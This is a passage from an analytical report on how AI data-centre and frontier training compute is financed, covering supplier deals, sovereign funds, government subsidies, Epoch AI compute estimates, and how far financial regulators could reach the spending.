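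Some supplier support involves no upfront payment. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave failed to sell to other customers. The deal was initially valued at $6.3 billion and runs until April 2032. This commitment may lead lenders to charge CoreWeave less or lend it more. A breakdown of capex by funding source would count those loans as debt and omit Nvidia's support.

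In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs 6 GW of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches set levels. If OpenAI sells those shares to help pay for the chips, AMD's shareholders will have given it a discount. AMD's customers appear to pay the full price in the meantime, so no count of money raised includes the arrangement.

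In its April 2026 review, the IMF says that some companies in the AI supply chain have "increasingly relied on circular financing" and judges the effect on financial stability to be modest so far. It links the risk to a slowdown in AI investment, which it thought a long war in the Middle East could cause. While a customer is growing, its supplier gains from both sales and the rising value of its stake. The IMF is right to worry about a slowdown because, if demand falls, the supplier loses sales and its shares in the customer lose value at the same time, and any guarantee it has given falls due.

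### Sovereign funds

Sovereign investment is hard to count because the funds invest at several points in the funding chain. Mubadala, a state investment company in Abu Dhabi, has money in a frontier developer, a data-centre builder and a private credit manager.

In 2024, a Mubadala subsidiary agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money went to FTX's creditors rather than Anthropic, so the purchase did not fund any compute, although it would appear on a list of sovereign stakes in AI developers.

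Mubadala's investment arm also co-led a funding round of about $1.4 billion in 2025, with Valor Equity Partners, for Crusoe, which builds data centres, including the Stargate campus at Abilene. This money can correctly be classified in more than one way. A venture database counts the round as venture capital, a study of project finance might count it as the owner's equity in a campus, and a tally of sovereign investment would count Mubadala's part again.

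Sovereign money is harder to trace when it passes through private credit. Since 2024, a group led by Mubadala has owned 68 percent of Fortress Investment Group, an American firm that manages credit funds. If Mubadala put $100 into one of these funds and the fund lent it to a data-centre developer, the developer's records would show a private loan. The $100 would therefore count as private credit in a split based on borrowers' accounts, but as sovereign money in a split based on the original savers.

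MGX, a technology investor that Mubadala set up with the Abu Dhabi company G42, creates another overlap. MGX invested in OpenAI, and both were among the four companies that committed the first equity to Stargate. Money that MGX paid for OpenAI shares could therefore reappear as part of OpenAI's contribution to Stargate, alongside MGX's direct contribution.

Global SWF, a data firm that tracks state-owned investors, added up individual deals and put sovereign investment in AI and digital businesses at about $66 billion in 2025. That equals 16 percent of the five hyperscalers' capex that year, but the share of capex that sovereign funds paid for could be higher or lower. The total includes digital companies with little connection to AI, and may include shares bought from earlier investors, as in the FTX sale. It also misses most of what sovereign funds lend through outside credit managers.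 No published data allow an estimate of the net error. A split of capex should leave sovereign funds out of its main rows and show them, if at all, in a note on who owns the equity and credit already counted.

### What governments contribute

Governments support AI compute by spending directly, buying shares, lending money and giving tax breaks. A headline figure that adds these together combines sums with very different costs to the state.

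*Direct spending* is the simplest to count. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, cost roughly €500 million to build and run. The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, covered half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia covered a quarter each. Scientists and companies use the machine partly to train AI models. Its cost counts toward worldwide data centre spending but not toward hyperscaler capex.

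The third phase of China's national chip fund, an example of *equity*, started in 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. The banks have up to ten years to pay in their share, so the $47 billion is a commitment, not one year's funding. Because the fund invests in the chip industry, it would count towards Aldasoro and colleagues' total that includes chip factories, but not towards a total for data centres. The United States has also taken equity; in August 2025 the federal government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not paid. Listing both the grants and the share purchase would count the $8.9 billion twice.

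The size of a government loan overstates the support it provides. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan to help the power company Constellation restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the plant's electricity for 20 years. If, for illustration, the government charged one percentage point less than a commercial lender, the subsidy would be about $10 million a year. Neither Microsoft's capex nor Morgan Stanley's $2.9 trillion figure includes the loan.

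*Tax relief* is probably the largest form of support for American data centres, and the hardest to include in a split by funding source. At an illustrative rate of 6 percent, a state's sales-tax exemption on the equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's standard campus would save the owner $336 million, about 4 percent of the campus's total cost. The owner would save again each time it replaced the chips. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million in tax revenue in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's research commission. Good Jobs First, which campaigns for more disclosure of business subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year. It also reported that Texas had, in less than two years, raised its forecast of the cost for a single year from $130 million to $1 billion.

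A sales-tax exemption lowers the capex a company records, so the exemption does not appear in the split. The 2025 federal tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company paying the 21 percent federal rate can cut its tax by up to $210 million in the year it buys $1 billion of servers, but it pays more tax in later years because it has used up the deduction. The lower tax bill raises operating cash flow, so a split of capex counts the saving as the company's own money.

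| Form of support | Example | Where it appears in a split of hyperscaler capex |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | JUPITER, Germany | Nowhere |
| Equity | China's chip fund; Intel | Nowhere; a hyperscaler's share sale to a state would count as equity |
| Loans | Three Mile Island restart | Nowhere; a state loan to a hyperscaler would count as debt |
| Sales-tax exemption | Virginia | Nowhere, because it lowers recorded capex |
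| Faster tax deductions | US federal law of 2025 | Operating cash flow |

Whether a tax exemption counts as funding also depends on what would have happened without it. Virginia's research commission estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data-centre investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state otherwise. This estimate concerns only location. If most of those companies would have built in Ohio or Texas instead, the exemption paid for very little additional computing, though the companies still kept the tax savings.

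## From AI capital spending to frontier training compute

Data-centre totals, hyperscaler capex and tallies of AI debt all include computers that recommend videos, answer customers' questions or run other companies' software. To get from these totals to frontier training, an analyst has to estimate how many of the purchased chips are running, how many of the running chips frontier developers use, and how much of that use is for research and training. A small part of the research and training compute goes into the final training runs that produce released models.

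The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The last three rows of this table are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates and Anthropic's accounts.

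| End of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of AI compute in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold to date | about 20 | |
| AI chips in use | about 16 | 100% |
| Used by five frontier developers | 6.1 | 38% |
| Their research and training | 3.1–4.1 | 19–25% |
| Their final training runs | 0.3–0.9 | 2–6% |

The five developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). The ranges in the last two rows reflect uncertainty only in the split between research and serving and in the cost of final runs, but the other estimates are uncertain too.

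### Chips in use

A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse or waiting for power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gets 16 million by assuming that chips start running a quarter after they are sold. With a two-quarter delay, only about 12 million were running. CoreWeave took about three months to install its hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, which supports the shorter delay. But Nvidia often sells to server makers first, so its sales can run ahead of deliveries to cloud companies.

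The developers' share depends on the delay. Their 6.1 million is 38 percent of the 16 million under the shorter delay, but 51 percent of the 12 million under the longer one. Epoch AI wrote in May that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but with its newer estimates that is true only under the shorter delay.

### What the frontier developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate and a 90 percent interval for each developer, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

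| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Among the large users, the evidence is best for OpenAI because it disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI estimated which Nvidia models OpenAI was using and converted this capacity into a number of chips. As a check, it divided the $16 billion that OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025, according to press reports, by plausible hourly prices and got a similar number.

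The figure for Anthropic depends partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. A press report on Anthropic's spending, cited by Epoch AI, proved close to the company's own figures. It said Anthropic's compute bill would rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and Anthropic later disclosed $8.95 billion for the two quarters together.

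Google and Meta own their chips but share them among many uses. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents machines to outsiders and also runs Google's Gemini models for companies. The other half supports DeepMind and services such as recommendations. Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and outside analysts thought these systems and frontier AI each used about half in mid-2025. Epoch AI had no internal figures from either company, so its interval for DeepMind is wide.

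The total also omits some frontier work. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI does not count, and including them might raise OpenAI's compute by a quarter. Epoch AI's estimates do not yet cover Amazon, Microsoft or the Chinese developers, which also train models.

### Research and training against serving users

OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest for serving users, according to Epoch AI's analysis of press reports. The share for research and training was higher in 2024.

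Anthropic's accounts are firmer evidence. Tom's Hardware calculates that training, research and internal use made up at least $1.20 billion of the $2.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2025, or about 51 percent, and at least 66 percent a year later. The share rose at Anthropic while it fell at OpenAI, so a single percentage for the whole industry would be a guess. The table above applies a range of half to two thirds to all five developers, although Google, Meta and SpaceX publish no comparable figures.

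Anthropic's 66 percent includes its employees' use of Claude, some of which is ordinary office work. Anthropic also reports that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so it might have spent more on serving them if it had had more chips. Meanwhile, serving each task became cheaper. A developer can therefore raise its training share by making its models more efficient, without buying more chips for research.

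### Final training runs

Most research compute never goes into a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), writing for Epoch AI, compared three companies:

| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
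| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that published their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs themselves:

*cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

For the main stage of training, Denain and Wu let utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, range from 15 to 35 percent, and the price from $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A hypothetical run of 10²⁵ operations on the Nvidia H800, the chip they assume, would cost about $12 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and about $56 million at 15 percent and $3.00. The final-run shares therefore have wide margins of error, even though the research totals come from company accounts. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video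 models.

The other 80 to 90 percent goes to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never release. Compute for final training runs also does not necessarily grow in step with capex. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while data centre construction continued.

### The frontier developers' share of new spending

The 38 percent is a share of all the chips running at the end of 2025, but a split of capital spending covers only new purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry, so their share of new purchases should be larger.

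Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI would add 3.1–4.1 GW during the year and Anthropic 3.6–4.6 GW. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per GW, these additions would cost $275–357 billion, or 27 to 36 percent of the $1 trillion that Goldman's economists expect the world to invest in AI in 2026. If half to two thirds of the capacity goes to research and training, those uses would account for about $140–240 billion of the year's investment.

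This estimate is rough because builders spend some of the money a year or more before a site opens, and part of Anthropic's growth comes from SpaceX machines that already existed. Still, it shows that a developer's compute bill is a poor measure of the capital behind it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but the capacity it is expected to add would cost $127–168 billion. Others have to raise most of that before OpenAI pays to use the capacity.

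### Who owns the machines and who pays the bills

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers own few of the chips they use. This table covers the five largest American users and the two Chinese companies that have published figures.

| Developer | Who owns the machines | Who pays the bill | Outside money behind them |
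|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet | Alphabet's bonds and share sales |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mostly Meta; also Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Meta | Meta's bonds and preferred shares; the Hyperion vehicle's debt |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | OpenAI, from revenue and share sales | Private investors in OpenAI; its suppliers' bonds, shares and leases |
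| Anthropic | Amazon and Google; from 2026 also SpaceX, Microsoft and others | Anthropic, from revenue and share sales | Public and private investors in Anthropic; its suppliers' borrowing |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX and leasing vehicles | SpaceX | SpaceX's share sale and bonds; Valor's vehicle; Saturn from 2027 |
| MiniMax | Cloud companies | MiniMax | Buyers of its Hong Kong shares |
| Z.ai | Mostly outside computing services; some equipment of its own | Z.ai | Buyers of its Hong Kong shares |

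The two Chinese companies together spent $357 million on research compute, about 7 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024, so they hardly affect a worldwide split. Larger Chinese developers such as Alibaba and ByteDance might, but they publish no comparable figures. Z.ai's figure leaves out the cost of its own machines.

Anthropic's accounts show that investors' money and compute spending can be almost unconnected. According to Tom's Hardware, the company kept 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for serving, partners and marketing. That was about $10.8 billion, almost twice the $5.93 billion it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion. Revenue from customers could therefore have paid for all of Anthropic's training compute in that period, even while it was raising tens of billions of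 dollars from investors.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit.

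The share sale that Anthropic was planning in October closed on 20 November and raised about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. Most of the seven supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so this is another case of suppliers funding a customer. The sale brought in far more than the $70.7 billion of compute commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). The $107.3 billion in that headline leaves out extra shares that the underwriters bought before the closing. Anthropic's total commitments are $900.9 billion, so future revenue will have to pay for most of them.

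Those commitments will also change whose borrowing supports Anthropic's training. The deals with named suppliers total about $800 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for about a third. Chip leases from Broadcom and future orders from TPU suppliers, including Google, account for somewhat more than a third. About a quarter, $206 billion, is with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, which depend much more on outside money. The $206 billion is an upper estimate because the SpaceX and Nscale figures are maximums and Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX deal, the largest of the three, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

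xAI built the Colossus data centres in Memphis while it was a separate company. SpaceX now owns xAI and rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. The money that xAI's investors and lenders put into training Musk's models has therefore ended up supporting a competitor, which pays SpaceX from its own revenue. Hindustan Times puts SpaceX's June share sale at $86 billion, some of which may support Anthropic's compute in the same way.

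### One campus, from OpenAI's customers to the landlord's lenders

Several companies can fund one AI developer's compute, as at the campus in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI uses the campus, Oracle supplies the computing, and a venture that includes the data center developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl owns the property. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it had begun running early training and inference work there, so the same machines were used for both.

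Construction loans covered $9.4 billion of the $15 billion property venture for the campus, leaving its owners to supply $5.6 billion. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would lease the site for 15 years and buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips for it, for roughly $40 billion. The property and chips together come to about $55 billion, close to the $49 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh's standard costs imply for a 1.2 GW campus.

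Nobody has published how Oracle paid for the chips, and its bonds are not tied to one site. The next table therefore assumes that Oracle funded the chips the same way it funded its whole business in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast implies that Oracle's operating cash flow could cover about 42 percent of its capex that year. The table splits the remainder between bonds and shares in proportion to the $35 billion of bonds and $30 billion of ordinary shares that Oracle sold in 2026.

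| Who funded the Abilene campus | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's operating cash | 16.8 | 31% |
| Oracle's bonds | 12.5 | 23% |
| Oracle's share sales | 10.7 | 19% |
| Loans to the landlord | 9.4 | 17% |
| The landlord's own money | 5.6 | 10% |

On these assumptions, debt paid for 40 percent of the campus. The true mix probably differs, because Oracle bought many of the chips in 2025, when it had sold fewer shares. Debt's share would be 17 percent if Oracle had paid for every chip in cash and 90 percent if it had borrowed for every chip. The landlord's loans are the only debt that outsiders can connect to the site.

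OpenAI pays later, for using the machines. It said in September 2025 that its agreement with Oracle for 4.5 GW of additional capacity was worth more than $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026. Building 4.5 GW would cost about $185 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's price, so if OpenAI paid in full, Oracle would have about $115 billion left for electricity, staff, interest and profit. OpenAI's customers and investors would then have paid for the machines within five years, several times faster than Oracle pays its landlords.

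OpenAI publishes no accounts, so it is unknown how much of the money for its payments comes from customers and how much from investors. It could have received up to $97 billion from investors in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice its compute budget for the year, so investors could have covered the entire bill. Anthropic's accounts give reason not to assume that they did.

OpenAI's payments help Oracle pay rent, and the landlord uses that rent to repay its loans. OpenAI's agreement runs for five years but Oracle's lease runs for 15, so the landlord's lenders would keep their claim on Oracle's rent if OpenAI left. Oracle has used the same arrangement at other OpenAI sites, including the Michigan campus whose notes it guarantees.

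### Why training may be funded differently from other AI computing

The five frontier developers used 38 percent of AI compute, but they are not representative of its owners. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost everything, account for 48 percent of the five companies' combined compute. Google and Meta, which mostly buy their own machines, account for 42 percent, and SpaceX for 10 percent. The funding split for training therefore depends heavily on who supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, while the split for all AI capex depends mostly on the hyperscalers' own accounts.

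A few sites can also dominate the result. Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute, and Amazon could pay for it from its own cash. xAI's investors and lenders funded the two Colossus sites, which held most of SpaceXAI's compute. At Abilene, landlords and their lenders paid for the buildings. If a developer moved its largest training runs from an Amazon site to an Oracle site, the funding mix behind those runs would change greatly even if worldwide capex stayed the same.

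Within a single company, training and serving may differ less in how they are funded. In Anthropic's shared pool, a chip might train a model at night and serve customers in the morning, and the loan that paid for it supports both. Dividing the chip's cost by hours of use gives both activities the same funding mix. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 could have paid for both, so the period doesn't fit the alternative view that customers pay for serving and investors pay for research. That view is reasonable for a young developer, since research brings in no revenue until later.

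### Whether the evidence supports a split

For frontier training compute, the evidence supports a numerical estimate for only one funding source, the operating cash of the companies that own the machines. That estimate is a wide range and covers only compute in use at the end of 2025. It weights the five developers by Epoch AI's central estimates and assumes that each devotes the same share of its compute to training.

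| Assumption | Case with the most cash | Case with the least cash |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' purchases | Paid entirely from operating cash | 60% from operating cash, because all new borrowing went to capex |
| Buildings and power for those machines | Hyperscalers bought them | Landlords paid for all of them, 32% of the total cost |
| OpenAI's machines | All belong to hyperscalers that could pay in cash | Half belong to companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave that had no cash to spare |
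| SpaceXAI's machines | No operating cash | No operating cash |
| **Share paid from operating cash** | **90%** | **31%** |

Both cases are extreme. Hyperscalers owned some of their buildings and leased others, and they borrowed partly to build reserves. The figure is probably above the middle of the range, since most of the chips date from years when the largest companies could easily pay for them, but no published data narrow the range.

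The rest came from bonds, loans to landlords, private credit and share sales, but there is too little evidence to divide it among them. In the low case, borrowing would have paid for more than operating cash did, so it is uncertain which of the two was the largest source.

Operating cash will probably pay for a smaller share of the training compute that companies buy in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have each had quarters in which capex exceeded operating cash flow, and OpenAI and Anthropic are taking more capacity from Oracle, SpaceX and neoclouds. Estimating a range for 2026 would require knowing how much computing each supplier provides to each developer, and neither side publishes that.

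## How much of the spending regulators could reach

Regulatory reach is the power of a financial authority to observe, price, limit or forbid a given flow of money. An authority's hold on the money behind AI compute can take one of four degrees:

1. It has no hold, because no financial rule applies to the decision to spend.
2. It can see the money, usually in a published filing, but cannot change the terms.
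3. It can change the price of the money through capital rules, which set how much shareholders' money a bank or insurer must keep behind each loan or bond.
4. It can limit the money or forbid it.

The table gives the strongest hold that American authorities have on each source.

| Source of money | Strongest hold | Authority and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | None | No financial rule applies; the accounts show the spending afterwards |
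| Public share sales | See | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires disclosure but does not judge the investment |
| Private share sales | See, barely | The company files a short notice with the SEC and no accounts |
| Corporate bonds | Price, where insurers buy them | State insurance regulators set capital charges |
| Securitizations | Price, where insurers or banks buy them | The same charges, and bank capital rules |
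| Private credit | Price, where insurers or banks supply the money | Insurers' charges, and capital rules for banks that lend to the funds |
| Bank loans | Limit | Bank supervisors cap lending to one borrower |
| Foreign and sovereign stakes | Forbid | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews them and the president can block them |
| Suppliers' guarantees | See | Accounting rules require notes on large guarantees |

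Authorities outside finance have more power over spending from operating cash than any authority in the table. A county, for example, can refuse a building permit regardless of how the owner plans to pay.

Insurers' capital charges depend mainly on credit ratings. Under the state regulators' shared formula, a life insurer that buys $1 billion of bonds rated A+, the rating of the Hyperion notes, needs about $6.6 million of capital before adjustments. For bonds rated BB, just below investment grade, it needs about $45 million. If regulators judged a private data-centre deal rated A+ to be as risky as BB bonds, they could raise the capital required almost sevenfold without banning insurers from buying it.

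Capital rules for banks move the price less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank must fund 10 percent of a construction loan with shareholders' money, that shareholders expect to earn 12 percent a year and that the bank's other funding costs 5 percent. If supervisors raised the requirement to 15 percent, the loan would cost the bank more by

*5% × (12% − 5%) = 0.35 percentage points a year.*

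If debt covered 80 percent of Van Nieuwerburgh's standard campus, the owner would owe $6.6 billion and pay about $23 million a year in extra interest. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $2.7 billion a year that a campus of that size would bring in at the average rate OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle. American rules already require banks to hold 50 percent more capital against many construction loans when the developer has put in less than 15 percent of the finished value.

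The cap on lending to one borrower is a stronger power, but it applies to one bank at a time. An American national bank may generally lend a single borrower up to 15 percent of its capital. For a bank with $300 billion of capital, that is $45 billion, far more than the $18 billion loan for Oracle's site in New Mexico. Banks also usually share loans of that size.

CFIUS can stop a deal, but its remit is narrow. It reviews foreign purchases that bring control of an American company, or special rights in one that handles sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. It generally does not review ordinary loans. The committee could examine a purchase by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala of a large stake in a frontier developer, but it would probably have nothing to review if Mubadala put the same money into an American credit fund that lent to a data-centre developer.

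Guarantees and long contracts are the largest item that authorities can see but do little about. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that seven companies had signed but not begun, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the seven as Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Most of this money may never change hands, and the Fed cautions that the undiscounted totals are not comparable with debt. But the promises let weaker companies borrow, and the companies that make them face no capital rules because they are neither banks nor insurers.

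### Bonds, private credit and the rest as shares of the total

Morgan Stanley's 2025 split of $2.9 trillion gives a first answer. This is arithmetic on the bank's numbers and not a claim the bank made:

- bonds and securitizations: (200 + 150) ÷ 2,900 = 12 percent;
- with private credit: (350 + 800) ÷ 2,900 = 40 percent;
- everything except hyperscalers' cash: (1,150 + 350) ÷ 2,900 = 52 percent.

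Regulators can see most of the 40 percent, or influence its price through the insurers and banks that fund it. They can limit at most the 12 percent that Morgan Stanley groups together as bank loans, sovereign money, private equity and venture capital, and they can hardly see the last two. They have no hold on the remaining 48 percent, which is cash.

The 40 percent figure is uncertain. If private credit supplied half of the bank's residual instead of 70 percent, the figure would be 32 percent, and at 80 percent it would be 44. The assumption about hyperscalers' bond sales matters more. If they had planned to sell the $600 billion of debt that Patkar thought their ratings could bear, the three shares would have been 26, 53 and 66 percent. They did borrow far more than the forecast assumed.

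The 2026 estimate follows the same steps with newer figures. It starts with the $1 trillion that Goldman's economists expect the world to invest in AI, then subtracts Van Nieuwerburgh's $801 billion of hyperscaler capex and the $27 billion of securitizations that Patkar and colleagues forecast for the year. The table divides the remaining $172 billion 70/30, as Morgan Stanley did. The middle column assumes that hyperscalers pay for capex with operating cash first, so outside money covers only the $93 billion shortfall. The last column assumes that all of their expected $400 billion of borrowing goes to capex.

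| Cumulative share of the total | Morgan Stanley, 2025–2028 | 2026, cash counted first | 2026, all borrowing goes to capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and securitizations | 12% | 12% | 43% |
| With private credit | 40% | 24% | 55% |
| Everything except hyperscalers' operating cash | 52% | 29% | 60% |

The last column is closer to Morgan Stanley's method, which also subtracts bonds from capex. By that method, the share not paid from the hyperscalers' cash has grown from 52 to about 60 percent, and corporate bonds account for nearly all of the increase. The middle column treats the whole shortfall as bonds, though companies also sold shares and spent savings. Both 2026 columns rely on the 70/30 guess. They also divide capex that includes Amazon's warehouses by an AI-only total, which makes the cash share somewhat too large.

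### Reach over frontier training

If operating cash paid for 31 to 90 percent of the frontier training compute in use at the end of 2025, financial authorities could have had some influence over the remaining 10 to 69 percent of the spending. Where they could have had that influence varies considerably by developer.

| Developer | Share of the five developers' compute | Where a financial authority could act |
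|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | Lenders to its landlords; buyers of Oracle's bonds; foreign shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | Disclosure of Alphabet's bonds and shares |
| Anthropic | 19% | Disclosure, since it sold shares to the public; lenders to its newer suppliers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | Disclosure; insurers that hold Hyperion notes |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | Insurers and funds that hold Saturn's bonds; disclosure |

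Authorities can do little more than monitor the spending of Google and Meta, which account for 42 percent of the compute. Both companies still covered most of their capital spending with operating cash in the third quarter of 2026. Higher capital charges on Hyperion's notes would have raised Meta's rent, but Meta could have financed the campus for less with its own bonds.

SpaceX, the smallest of the five, is the most exposed because lenders supplied around 90% of the price of Saturn's chips and the company plans to triple its investment in 2027.

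A supervisor cannot read OpenAI's accounts, but it can examine a bank that lent to the landlord at Abilene, and it could make such loans more expensive for the next site. This would affect OpenAI only if Oracle or the landlord could not pay the extra cost. Anthropic publishes accounts, which show that its customers' payments could have covered its training costs in the first half of 2026. An authority could see this but could not act on it. Anthropic's exposure to lenders will grow as it takes capacity from SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda.

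Even where regulators have authority over a developer's funding, they can't choose what the developer gives up. If higher borrowing costs left Meta with a tenth fewer new chips than it wanted, it could take them from the systems that choose advertisements and leave research alone. Anthropic, in the same position, could serve fewer customers. A company that thinks its future depends on its next model will probably protect training. A company short of revenue is more likely to cut research because, unlike research, serving customers brings in money this year.

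### The average dollar and the next dollar

Given these shares, regulators' reach could be small or large, depending on which spending one considers. The case that it is small starts with the richest companies' cash, which Patkar and colleagues expected in 2025 to far exceed those companies' capex. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve said strong cash flows had reduced the hyperscalers' need to issue debt until that year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). TNOnline's *Fed*, a Brazilian report, says Fed governor Michael Barr told an audience in Milan that he was less worried about direct losses because the amount of debt behind the boom was still limited. These sources were written for bond investors or about financial stability, not about slowing AI, but financial authorities have little control over a boom that uses little debt.

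Menzie Chinn and Matt Brill argue the opposite. On Econbrowser, Chinn uses the pecking-order argument to suggest that bond yields may now affect the hyperscalers' plans. Brill, whose firm buys these bonds, writes that the pace of AI investment depends partly on whether debt markets stay receptive. He has an interest in saying so, because he is holding back money to invest as the bonds get cheaper, and a borrower that believes it needs him will offer better terms. But his claim is about the next dollar of investment, which can matter more than the average dollar, as a hypothetical example shows.

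A hypothetical company earns $100 and spends all of it on servers. Next year it will earn $110 and wants to spend $150, so it must borrow $40. Lenders would supply 27 percent of next year's spending but 80 percent of the increase. If they refused, its spending would grow by 10 percent instead of 50.

Real figures for the hyperscalers are less dramatic. Brill expects their free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027, and Goldman expects capex of $1.2 trillion, so outside money would pay for 17 percent of the year's spending. Without it, they could still spend about $1 trillion, which is 25 percent more than in 2026 instead of 50 percent more. Capex would rise by about $400 billion, and the shortfall would widen by between $107 billion and $177 billion, depending on the estimate of 2026 cash flow, so outside money would pay for 27 to 44 percent of the increase.

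In gross terms, most of the hyperscalers' additional capex in 2026 was borrowed. Their borrowing was set to rise by at least $235 billion and their capex by $385 billion, a ratio of 61 percent. In net terms, most of it was not borrowed, because much of the borrowed money went into reserves or stakes in other companies. The net figure is the better measure of how much spending regulators could reach, because a company with borrowed money in the bank can still spend it after an authority has closed the debt market.

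These totals also combine five companies that fund their spending differently. Microsoft's next dollar of spending comes from cash, while Oracle's came almost entirely from lenders and shareholders, as did the neoclouds'.

Lenders pulled back from AI companies in September and October 2026 without any regulator telling them to, which offers a test of how much spending regulators could reach by restricting lending. The richest companies did not slow down, and the four largest planned to spend more in the fourth quarter than in the third. That fits the view that regulators could reach only a small share of the spending, though the test was short. Most of the chips that arrived in October had been on order for months, the companies had borrowed heavily in the summer, and investors were buying their bonds again within weeks. Companies also borrow well ahead of construction, so losing access to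 loans and bonds might not slow construction until a year or more later.

Weaker companies such as Nebius and CoreWeave came under financing pressure immediately. Some lenders grew reluctant to add AI exposure and some borrowers shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The article also cites a Moody's warning that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that mature in 2027–2029. Refinancing gives lenders a second chance to refuse funding, including for machines already running.

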